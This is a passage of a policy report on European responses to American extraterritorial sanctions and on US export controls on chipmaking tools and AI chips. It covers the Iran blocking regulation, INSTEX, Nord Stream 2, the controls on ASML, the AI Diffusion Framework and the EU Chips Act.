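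In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions. The European Commission added the newer American laws on Iran to the blocking regulation's annex in June, and the change took effect on 7 August.

Large companies left anyway. Total had signed a contract in 2017 to develop another phase of South Pars, the field over which it had defied Clinton. It asked for an American waiver, did not get one, and withdrew. The company explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States, but had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Maersk, Siemens and the carmaker PSA also stopped or wound down their Iranian business. In November 2018 SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages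 between banks, disconnected a number of Iranian banks.

Companies could present such decisions as commercial judgments, and a blocking law is hard to enforce against a company that gives no reasons. This problem reached the EU's highest court in the case of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany. In 2018 a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom ended all its phone and internet contracts with the bank early, without explanation and without asking the Commission for an exemption. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and a Hamburg court asked the EU court for guidance.

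The ruling, summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), strengthened the regulation by holding that its ban on complying with American sanctions applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply, and that private parties can rely on the ban in civil suits. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove otherwise.

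The court also held that a national court may cancel the termination only if this doesn't cause the company disproportionate economic loss, because EU law also protects the freedom to conduct a business. The judge must weigh the purpose of the regulation against the likelihood and size of the loss, and may hold it against the company that it never sought an exemption. This limit gives companies with the most American business, such as Deutsche Telekom, the strongest argument for escaping the regulation, since they have the most to lose. They are also the companies to which the regulation matters most. It seldom matters to a company with no American business, which can keep trading with Iran anyway.

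### INSTEX

European governments also tried to remove the need for banks. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), a state-owned company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money across borders.

INSTEX would have worked by matching debts. Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian company buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. INSTEX would arrange for the Italian buyer to pay the German seller in euros. Its Iranian counterpart, the Special Trade and Finance Instrument, would arrange for the hospital to pay the pistachio grower in rials. This would settle both debts without any bank making a payment to or from Iran.

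The scheme works only if trade is roughly balanced. Europe had bought a lot of Iranian oil, but those purchases ended in May 2019 when Trump cancelled the waivers that had allowed them. European companies then had more to sell to Iran than Iran could sell to them, so INSTEX collected too few euros from European importers to pay the exporters. Governments could have lent it the difference. They never worked out how, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, whose author had helped write an early proposal for such a company.

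INSTEX completed one transaction, a March 2020 sale of blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000. American sanctions exempted medicine, so the sale didn't test what Washington would tolerate. The company later sought a French banking license, which would have let it process payments itself, but gave up in early 2022. On 9 March 2023, its ten shareholder governments voted to close it.

In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran for blocking every proposal after the first. Iran's foreign ministry, Financial Tribune reported, said the Europeans had themselves offered INSTEX as a way to keep their promises under the nuclear agreement. Bourse & Bazaar accepts that Iran was uncooperative but puts most of the blame on Europe. Junior diplomats ran the company at first, finance ministries and central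 banks were reluctant to help a project meant to blunt American sanctions, and the governments invested very little. Iran's obstruction is enough to explain why a second medical shipment never went through, but not why the company had no plausible way to finance trade on the scale the nuclear agreement had promised.

### Nord Stream 2

The Nord Stream 2 dispute more closely resembled the 1982 dispute. Gazprom wanted to double its direct pipeline capacity to Germany under the Baltic Sea. The European companies involved included Wintershall of Germany and OMV of Austria, according to DW's *Europe-US energy row* (2017). In June 2017 the US Senate voted 98 to 2 for a bill that threatened sanctions on companies taking part in such projects.

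Germany's foreign minister, Sigmar Gabriel, and Austria's chancellor, Christian Kern, protested the same day in a statement, *Foreign Minister Gabriel and Austrian Federal Chancellor Kern* (German Foreign Office, 2017). They called the threatened sanctions illegal and accused the senators of wanting to sell American liquefied gas. "Europe's energy supply network is Europe's affair," they wrote. But Shagina's *A tale of two pipelines* points out that Poland and the Baltic states shared the American concerns, and that the pipeline would cost Ukraine the fees it earned for carrying Russian gas. In July, Gabriel welcomed a clause in the final law that required consultation with European partners (*Statement by Foreign Minister Gabriel on the adoption of US sanction laws*, German Foreign Office, 2017).

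In December 2019 Congress took up a narrower measure, first proposed by Senators Ted Cruz and Jeanne Shaheen, against companies that supplied ships for laying the pipes (Norton Rose Fulbright, *US House approves Nord Stream 2 and TurkStream sanctions; adoption appears likely*, 2019). Congress attached it to the annual defense budget, which passed the House by 377 to 48 and the Senate by 86 to 8 (OSW, *Sanctions against Nord Stream 2 in the US defence budget*, 2019). The administration would have 60 days to name the companies and individuals involved. They would then have 30 days to wind down their work, or lose their American visas and access to any property in the United States.

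Trump signed the law on 20 December. Within hours, Allseas, the Swiss-Dutch company laying the pipe, stopped work on an $11 billion project that was a few months from completion, as DW's *Germany, EU decry US Nord Stream sanctions* (2019) reported. Allseas stopped before the administration had named it. Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, called the law "a severe intervention in German and European internal affairs", and the EU objected too. But no European government ordered Allseas to continue, whereas Britain and France had ordered their companies to ignore Reagan's sanctions. The Commission can add a foreign law to the blocking regulation's annex unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, but it never added this one. It could list American chip controls in the same way, and the dispute over ASML's machines in 2026 brought calls for European countermeasures.

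Gazprom replaced Allseas with Russian ships, which resumed laying pipe a year later. Congress then widened the sanctions to companies that insured or certified the pipeline, and the Norwegian certifier DNV GL withdrew. In May 2021 the Biden administration found that the project's operating company, Nord Stream 2 AG, and its chief executive had met the conditions for sanctions, but it waived the sanctions in the national interest, as Albright had done for Total. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who had written a book about the 1982 dispute, signed the waiver. Germany promised in July to act if Russia used energy as a weapon, and Gazprom finished the pipeline in September.

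On 22 February 2022, after Russia recognized two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine, Scholz, by then chancellor, halted the approval the pipeline needed to operate. Biden imposed sanctions on Nord Stream 2 AG the next day, and the day after that Russia invaded Ukraine. The pipeline never delivered commercial gas. The American law had delayed it by about twenty-one months, so it was not yet running when the war began, but stopping it for good required a German decision.

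### Hubs and the ways around them

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a theory of why European companies gave in so quickly. They describe global finance and communications as networks in which a few points, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest. A bank joins the payment system that most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Businesses build hubs for efficiency and seldom think about which government will end up with power over those hubs.

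A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where guards can watch every inmate. It can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect corresponds loosely to training oversight, and the chokepoint effect to export denial. The government also needs institutions able to use its authority. The United States has a Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions. The EU has no equivalent, and it has controlled SWIFT only when its members, prodded by the United States, agreed unanimously on sanctions.

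Farrell and Newman's second claim is that coercion gives others a reason to build ways to bypass the hub. They cite the American decision in 2018 to cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, which seems to have pushed China's government toward making its own chips. Allies could do more damage than rivals, because West European states are the most likely to control important hubs or be able to build credible alternatives. Users stay with a hub as long as they gain more than they lose, and in 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that this was still true of Europe.

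The Iran case strongly supports the first claim. European governments objected, passed a law and founded a company to counter the sanctions, but businesses still obeyed the US Treasury. SWIFT's location in Belgium gave Europe little protection because SWIFT's member banks needed access to dollars. The pipeline fits the theory less well because Allseas was not a hub. Its specialized ships were hard to replace, as General Electric's rotors had been in 1982, and it had too much to lose in the United States to risk sanctions.

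The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Russia and China, the targets of sanctions, did build replacements. Europe, which Farrell and Newman thought best placed to do so, produced only INSTEX, which achieved little. Farrell and Newman had warned that such efforts might achieve little at first, and a few years is too short to settle a claim about slow erosion. Nephew also thought that Europe's compliance over Iran, though greater than in 1982, was brittle. But the theory doesn't say how heavy the burden must become before allies leave, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Europeans resented American pressure over Iran, but their trade with Iran was tiny compared with their trade with the United States.

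The argument has become more pressing as both sides use their leverage more often. Farrell and Newman returned to the subject in *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs), which argues that the United States must now defend itself against powers with chokepoints of their own. *Economic War Comes of Age* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a similar warning from Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations that overusing such leverage could erode the foundations of American power.

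### Why chips may differ from payments

A payment system is useful only if the people you want to pay also use it, so a small one is almost worthless. A chip's usefulness depends much less on who else has it. A few thousand European accelerators as fast as H100s would be enough for a training run at the EU's threshold, whether or not anyone else bought the same design. But most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips, and a new chipmaker has to persuade them to adapt, which weakens the contrast.

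Governments can also do more to create demand for chips than they could for trade with Iran. INSTEX needed thousands of private companies to risk American displeasure to serve Iranian customers. A government that wants European accelerators can buy them for its own data centers, and using them breaks no American rule, so users don't face the choice between the American market and a much smaller one that led Total to leave Iran.

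Losing a chip supplier also does harm more slowly than losing access to dollars. A bank that loses its dollar accounts is in trouble the same day, whereas a data center that loses its supplier still has its installed chips. That gives a government longer to find a substitute, but it will need the time, because a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of euros and takes years to build, while INSTEX required an office and a few dozen people at most.

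Chips and payments are most alike in how far American law reaches. Even if European chipmakers came to supply Europe without needing American permission, the foreign direct product rule could still force them to choose, as Total did over Iran, between a customer in China and their ties to the United States.

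## American controls on chipmaking tools and AI chips, 2018–2025

Between 2018 and 2025 American officials lobbied allied governments to use their own laws to block exports of chips and chipmaking tools to China. They also claimed authority under American law over the foreign companies that made these products, as Reagan had done with the European turbine makers.

| Step | How it came about | How long it lasted |
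|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal to license EUV machines for China, 2019 | American lobbying, Dutch decision | Still in force |
| Foreign direct product rule for Huawei, 2020 | Imposed | Still in force |
| Rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools, October 2022 | Imposed | Still in force, with amendments |
| Dutch and Japanese lists of chipmaking tools, 2023 | Negotiated | Still in force, with additions |
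| American licensing of two older ASML machines, November 2023 | Imposed | Ten months, until the Dutch took over |
| Foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools, December 2024 | Imposed, with 33 countries exempt | Still in force |
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Imposed | Four months, never enforced |
| 50 percent affiliates rule, September 2025 | Imposed | Six weeks, then suspended |

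Every step that allied governments agreed to is still in force. Some of the imposed steps have lasted too, but the two shortest-lived, the AI Diffusion Framework and the affiliates rule, were American rules that put new restrictions on allied countries or companies without their consent. Allied resentment was only one reason they didn't last. American chip companies disliked the framework as much as the Polish government did, and China, not Europe, got the affiliates rule suspended.

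### EUV machines and Huawei, 2018–2020

In 2018 a Chinese chipmaker, which press reports identified as SMIC, ordered an EUV machine from ASML for about $150 million. EUV machines were on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, so ASML needed a Dutch export license, which the Dutch government at first granted. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials then lobbied for months to stop the sale. They gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on China's likely use of the technology when he visited the White House in July 2019. The license had run out a few weeks earlier, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

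American officials had also looked for a way to block the sale themselves. Under the de minimis test, they could do so only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that they did not, according to Reuters, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch to block the sale.

The United States had a stronger tool for chips, the foreign direct product rule. The Commerce Department applied it to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, in May 2020 and tightened it in August. The rule covered TSMC because the company used American tools to make Huawei's chips. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September, although Huawei had brought in about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019. In 1982, Britain and France had ordered their companies to deliver goods despite American controls. No government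 gave TSMC such an order, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense.

### The rules of October 2022 and the allies' lists

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department, without an agreement with any ally, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the tools needed to make advanced chips. The package included two new foreign direct product rules, one for AI chips and one for supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau, which writes the department's export rules, also widened an existing rule for companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods.

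The package covered American people as well as goods. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had to withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced chip factories immediately, according to *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy. Their foreign competitors had to withdraw only engineers with American passports. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore keep selling and servicing machines where the American companies could not, and those companies complained.

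President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments over the following months, and the three reached an understanding in late January 2023. They published no text. Each government then wrote rules of its own:

- Japan added 23 types of chipmaking tool to its control list from 23 July 2023, including tools for cleaning, depositing, etching and printing. Exports to 42 friendly countries and territories were easier to license.
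- The Netherlands required licenses from 1 September 2023 for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors, and for some deposition tools. Immersion machines print finer lines by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named China as the target of its controls. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands each enforced controls under their own law, as CoCom members had. Unlike CoCom members, they had no common lists or vetoes and relied on an unpublished understanding and whatever trust they had built up.

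In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each imposed controls on goods outside the Wassenaar lists. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, therefore goes too far in holding that neither country can do so on its own. The Netherlands used an article of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods that lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. CSIS is right that such measures are slow and politically difficult. Because Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar lists, each government had to defend its controls at home as a national choice.

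### Older machines and servicing

The Dutch list left out two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can still make advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes. In October 2023 the Commerce Department claimed authority over these machines when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, if they contained any American content. From November, ASML needed American permission to ship them from the Netherlands to those factories.

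The American rule did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machine itself. On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced that it would control the machine, and from the next day ASML applied for its licenses in The Hague. This returned the decision on each sale to a government that answers to Dutch voters, though some press reports treated it as another Dutch concession. The restriction on Chinese buyers hardly changed, and American officials had no reason to oppose the move as long as the Dutch kept refusing licenses. The same week the bureau published controls of its own modeled on those of its partners.

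Lithography machines need constant adjustment, cleaning and replacement parts, and American officials wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from maintaining machines already installed in China's advanced factories. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that both governments had extended their controls to spare parts and upgrades, but not to the work of the engineers. The toolmakers argued that Chinese engineers trained on the machines would quickly take over, so a servicing ban would speed up China's independence and leave foreign companies knowing less about what happens inside Chinese factories.

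The toolmakers had a financial interest in the answer. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, and few factories would buy a machine that its maker refused to maintain. Their argument also assumes that Chinese engineers could service the machines nearly as well, which SMIC's experience gives some reason to doubt. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips on DUV machines, and Rhodium cites press reports that the share of usable chips rose from 20 to 40 percent in about a year, while foreign engineers could still visit. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that improvement depended on the foreign engineers.

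### What the gap let through

ASML's revenue from China grew fastest just after the United States began to restrict it.

| Year | China's share of machine sales | China's share of all sales | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 14% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 27% | €8.8 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | not given | about 20% | €7–8 billion |

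The 2022 and 2023 figures are from ASML's accounts. The 2024 and 2025 figures combine shares from Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* and CSIS with total sales from ASML (2026). Press reports often mix up the two kinds of share, which is why China appears as both 33 and 27 percent of ASML's business in 2025. The 2026 row applies ASML's October estimate of China's share to the sales forecast the company gave in January. Zhang (2026) reported the October estimate in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

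China supplied 46 percent of ASML's revenue in the third quarter of 2023, according to Caixin Global, though ASML sold it no EUV machines that quarter. Chinese chipmakers were buying ahead of the controls they expected, and ASML was also working through orders it had been too busy to fill.

It is harder to say how much of this trade American rules would have stopped. The US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party reported in October 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had spent $38 billion in 2024 on tools from the five largest suppliers, including ASML and Tokyo Electron. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of those suppliers' sales. The committee blamed some of this spending on differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules. But the total includes the three American toolmakers' own sales and many machines for older kinds of chips, which all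 three governments allowed, so the part due to those differences must be much smaller. ASML's €10.2 billion of sales to China in 2024 is an upper limit on how much of its trade American rules would have stopped.

### How the December 2024 rule reaches a foreign machine

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 organizations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary. The department also applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools, in two versions. One covers a short list of advanced tools going to China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The other covers a much longer list of tools, including fairly ordinary ones, when one of 16 named entities on the Entity List is the customer or otherwise takes part in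 the deal.

Both versions cover a foreign-built machine that meets the foreign direct product rule's usual tests. They also cover a machine that merely contains a part, such as a chip, from a plant whose major equipment is a direct product of American technology or software. This condition on parts is by far the broadest, because the Bureau of Industry and Security found American tools so common in chip factories that it presumes every chip has passed through at least one. A toolmaker whose machine contains even one chip must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

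The bureau also removed the de minimis threshold for these tools. Under the ordinary test, a foreign machine worth €40 million can contain €10 million of controlled American parts and still go to China without an American license. Under the new rule, a single chip of American origin is enough to require one. Modern chipmaking tools need chips to run. The zero threshold covers machines with American chips, and the foreign direct product rule covers machines with chips made abroad on American equipment. The 2019 audit of ASML's EUV machine would have ended differently under the zero threshold.

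Suppose a South Korean company designs and builds an etching machine for an advanced factory in China. The machine's control board holds a processor worth a few dollars, which TSMC made in Taiwan on equipment from Lam Research. If the machine is on the list, the Korean company needs an American license, even though the sale involves no American parts, employees or money.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* names 33 countries from which companies can ship advanced chipmaking tools without an American license, unless their parent company is based in China or another embargoed country. The list includes Japan and 25 of the 27 EU members, among them the Netherlands, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Israel. A country outside the list can get the same treatment for these tools by adopting equivalent controls.

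The bureau said it exempted governments that belong to the multilateral export control bodies and have the legal power to control the tools themselves, but this cannot fully explain the list. South Korea belongs to the same bodies and is not exempt, while Iceland and Bulgaria are exempt but have no important toolmakers. The list makes more sense as a product of negotiation. The Dutch and Japanese governments had already done most of what American officials wanted, and an American claim over ASML's sales would have endangered that cooperation. The exemption rewarded them, and the rule's application to other countries showed them what they would face without it.

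Despite the exemption, ASML would need an American license to send one of the older immersion machines from a warehouse in Singapore to a customer among the 16 entries, and its Chinese subsidiary would need one to move such a machine from one Chinese user to another. The United States can also withdraw the exemption by amending the list of countries, without a new law or new evidence about a machine's contents. Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to use the threat of withdrawal more than the Biden administration had.

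### ASML's American parts

American parts and technology reach ASML's machines in several ways, and the company could not escape American jurisdiction by changing a supplier or two.

The light source is the best-known dependence. Cymer, ASML's San Diego subsidiary, makes many of the lasers for the DUV machines as well as the EUV source. Gigaphoton of Japan already sells DUV lasers that work in ASML's machines, but there is no alternative to Cymer's EUV source. That source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the glowing vapor gives off the ultraviolet light. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006 and reached the brightness needed for mass production only around 2017. A company starting over outside the United States would know, as Cymer's engineers did not, that such a source can be built, but it would probably still need most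 of a decade.

ASML also develops and builds modules for its machines in Wilton, Connecticut, and writes software in California that adjusts chip patterns to correct for printing distortions. EUV lithography came partly out of American government laboratories. A consortium led by Intel paid for the research from 1997, and ASML joined it in 1999. The December 2024 rule covers the direct products of American technology as well as American parts, so moving the factories to Europe would not necessarily free ASML's machines from American controls.

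The last obstacle is the hundreds of ordinary chips that a lithography system needs, even if its laser is Japanese, its optics are German and the rest is Dutch. To escape the rule, those chips would have to come from factories that use no equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. Only Chinese chipmakers are trying hard to make chips without that equipment.

The chip industry's dependence on the United States is spread throughout the industry, whereas General Electric's hold over turbine makers in 1982 rested on one part and one license. ASML would have strong reasons to obey Washington even if its machines contained no American parts or technology, because it sells to Intel and Micron and employs thousands of people in the United States. A European government that wanted to free ASML from American control would therefore gain little by funding a new laser, and more from an arrangement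 like the one the Dutch reached in 2024, in which The Hague decides and Washington accepts the result.

### The affiliates rule and Nexperia

Listed companies can avoid the Entity List by buying through subsidiaries. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department closed this gap with a rule that treats any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones as listed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) confirms that the stakes of several listed owners are added together.

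The *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* from Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, illustrates how the rule adds up ownership stakes. If listed company A owns 35 percent of company C and listed company B owns another 15 percent, C is covered. If C owns half of company D, D is also covered, even though A and B together indirectly own only a quarter of it. An exporter who knows that a company has a listed owner but can't determine the size of the stake must get a license before shipping. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to companies outside the United States.

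The affiliates rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch company in Nijmegen that makes simple, cheap chips by the billion, many of them for cars. The United States had added Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, to the Entity List in December 2024. When the rule took effect, Nexperia became subject to the same restrictions as Wingtech.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law that had never been used before to bar Nexperia from moving assets, technology or management without his approval. A court in Amsterdam soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put an independent director in charge. Karremans said he feared Zhang was moving production and know-how out of Europe, and denied acting for the Americans. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch foreign ministry in June that Zhang would almost certainly have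 to go for Nexperia to escape the restrictions. CSIS concludes that American pressure was part of the cause, which is consistent with both Karremans's account and the court papers.

China retaliated on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70 percent of the company's chips. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production in Mexico. China then let some shipments resume, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, although the court's measures against Zhang remained in place. The retaliation hit a Dutch company and its customers in the car industry, even though the United States had written the rule.

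By then the United States had suspended the rule. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, the United States agreed to suspend it for a year from 10 November, and in exchange China suspended the worldwide controls on rare earth metals that it had announced on 9 October (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). The Dutch had been drawn into the dispute, but the United States and China settled its terms between themselves. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, and China extended its own concessions by two months on the same day (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*).

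### The AI Diffusion Framework

Earlier controls were aimed at China, even when they affected others. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that set limits for nearly every country. It required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exemptions and restrictions that varied across three tiers of countries. The administration wanted to stop smuggling through third countries and to keep the largest training runs in the United States and among close partners.

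CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries. The 18 countries in Tier 1 could buy AI chips without limit. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes were in Tier 3 and could buy almost none. Every other country was in Tier 2, with a cap equivalent to 49,901 Nvidia H100s through the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count against the cap. A company based in Tier 2 that met American security standards could apply for a larger allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

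The caps looked high compared with the thresholds in AI law. On the assumptions used earlier for chips in training, a Tier 2 country that pooled its whole allowance of 49,901 H100s could complete about 1.5×10^26 operations in 90 days, just passing the 10^26 line that the framework used to define the frontier. But the allowance covered three years and every user in the country, including hospitals, banks and universities. It also covered fewer of Nvidia's newest chips, which do several times the work of an H100. CSIS converted the cap into about 13,000 GB300s.

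Large American cloud companies got different terms. A single authorization let them build abroad freely, provided they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, at least three quarters in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. They also had to meet 19 requirements on security, record-keeping and reporting, including notifying the American government when someone trained a model above the threshold. This was the closest the United States has come to combining export controls with training oversight. The government would have received information about training runs in exchange for access to chips, in every country that wanted the chips.

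Ten EU members were in Tier 1: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states, were in Tier 2. A German company could have put as many accelerators as it could afford in a data center in Leipzig, but would have faced American limits in Wrocław, Poland, even though goods move freely between the two countries under the EU's single market. Rhodium Group described this as fracturing that market. CSIS thought the omissions reflected doubts about how well some governments enforced export controls, which may have been fair but were hard to explain to Poland, a loyal American ally.

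The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, saying that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and that it was an opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia and Oracle objected too. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, more than the 7 percent limit was likely to allow. CSIS argued that in the longer term, some Tier 2 countries might build a modest computing industry together, good enough that they would not need American permission, instead of working their way up to Tier 1 or turning to China. They might also favor openly published models, because the framework's controls on model weights did not apply to those.

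Defenders of the framework replied that the caps would have constrained few countries soon, because most of the world's AI data centers were already in the United States and Tier 1. They also argued that exempting the middle tier would have left a smuggling route open. Critics at CSIS answered that telling a country it was unlikely to win differs from forbidding it to try. The critics had the better case on allied chip programs, because a country has reason to prepare for a limit before it binds. No one can know how many countries would have built their own chip industry, because the framework never took effect.

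Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with the dozens of countries placed in a second tier.

### What governs chip exports to allies now

The framework went unenforced for eighteen months before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Advanced AI chips now need a license for export to China, to other countries on the American lists of security concerns, or to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Most European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can buy them without a license, and EU members face no caps or tiers.

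Allied data centers did acquire a new licensing requirement. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully train models on rented chips in another country, even if it could not have bought those chips. Now anyone supplying chips to a data center must get a license if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with Chinese parents. The limit is 12 million points on the American scale of chip performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, which would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February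 2027, to obtain a license.

The duty covers a data center's later conduct as well as the original sale, regardless of where the data center is or who owns it. A German operator that bought its Nvidia chips years ago needs American permission to take on a large Chinese customer now. The bureau also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licensing requirements or a lower status under American export rules. Allied governments had no vote on these measures, but governments and companies can comment until January.

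The rescission also left in place one part of the framework, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An accelerator designed in Europe and made there with American tools is under American jurisdiction if it is powerful enough, even when the buyer is European. Selling it in Europe requires no license today, but the Commerce Department could require one by adding a country to its list, as it has just done with Brazil.

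## European chip and computing programs, 2022–2026

Hardly any accelerators are designed and made in Europe, so the Commerce Department's authority over them covers very little today. American vendors supplied 96 percent of the AI chips sold in the EU in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). No factory in the EU takes outside orders for chips as advanced as the ones that train large models.

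Since 2022 the EU and its member states have started several programs to change this, and the American cutoff of two advanced AI models in June 2026 made them look more urgent. Most address only one or two of the four senses of sovereign compute. Europe has made the most progress on the location of data centers and the least on factories.

### The Chips Act of 2023

The Commission cites an estimate that a shortage of cheap chips cost European carmakers more than €100 billion in 2021 and 2022. In February 2022 it proposed the European Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The goal was for the EU to make 20 percent of the world's chips by value in 2030, about twice its share at the time.

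The Act has three pillars. The first provides EU funding for shared research facilities, chiefly pilot lines, which are small factories where companies can test a manufacturing process before investing in a full plant. The second makes it easier for national governments to subsidize a factory that is the first of its kind in Europe. EU law normally restricts such aid because rich member states could outbid poor ones. The third created a board of national officials to watch for shortages, and in a crisis it lets the Commission make subsidized factories fill priority orders first.

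Companies announced or planned about €80 billion of factory investment under the Act, and the Commission counts €52 billion as committed. By the end of 2025 it had approved eleven first-of-a-kind projects worth €31.6 billion in public and private money. It expects the EU's manufacturing capacity to rise by 30 percent, from 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030.

The EU's share of the world chip market is still below 10 percent, and its chip industry is growing far too slowly to double that share. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) cites a forecast that the world market will grow by 90 percent in 2026 alone, to $1.51 trillion. Most of the increase comes from AI processors and memory, which European companies hardly make.

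The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, had warned of this in April 2025. It judged that the EU was very unlikely to meet the 20 percent target, citing the Commission's forecast of 11.7 percent for 2030. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only about 5 percent of the €86 billion that the Act was supposed to mobilize. National governments and companies controlled the rest, so nobody could steer the money toward a common plan. The world's leading chipmakers, by comparison with the Act's €86 billion, had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023. The auditors also warned that a few large companies would receive most of the support, so one cancelled project could upset the whole program.

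The figure of less than 10 percent is also an odd measure of production. According to a footnote in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it counts the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, at every step from design software to packaging. It therefore includes ASML's sales of lithography machines but not the chips that Intel makes in Ireland. The 20 percent target was for production on EU soil. The Act's largest project would have succeeded by one of these measures and failed by the other.

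### Magdeburg, Dresden and Leixlip

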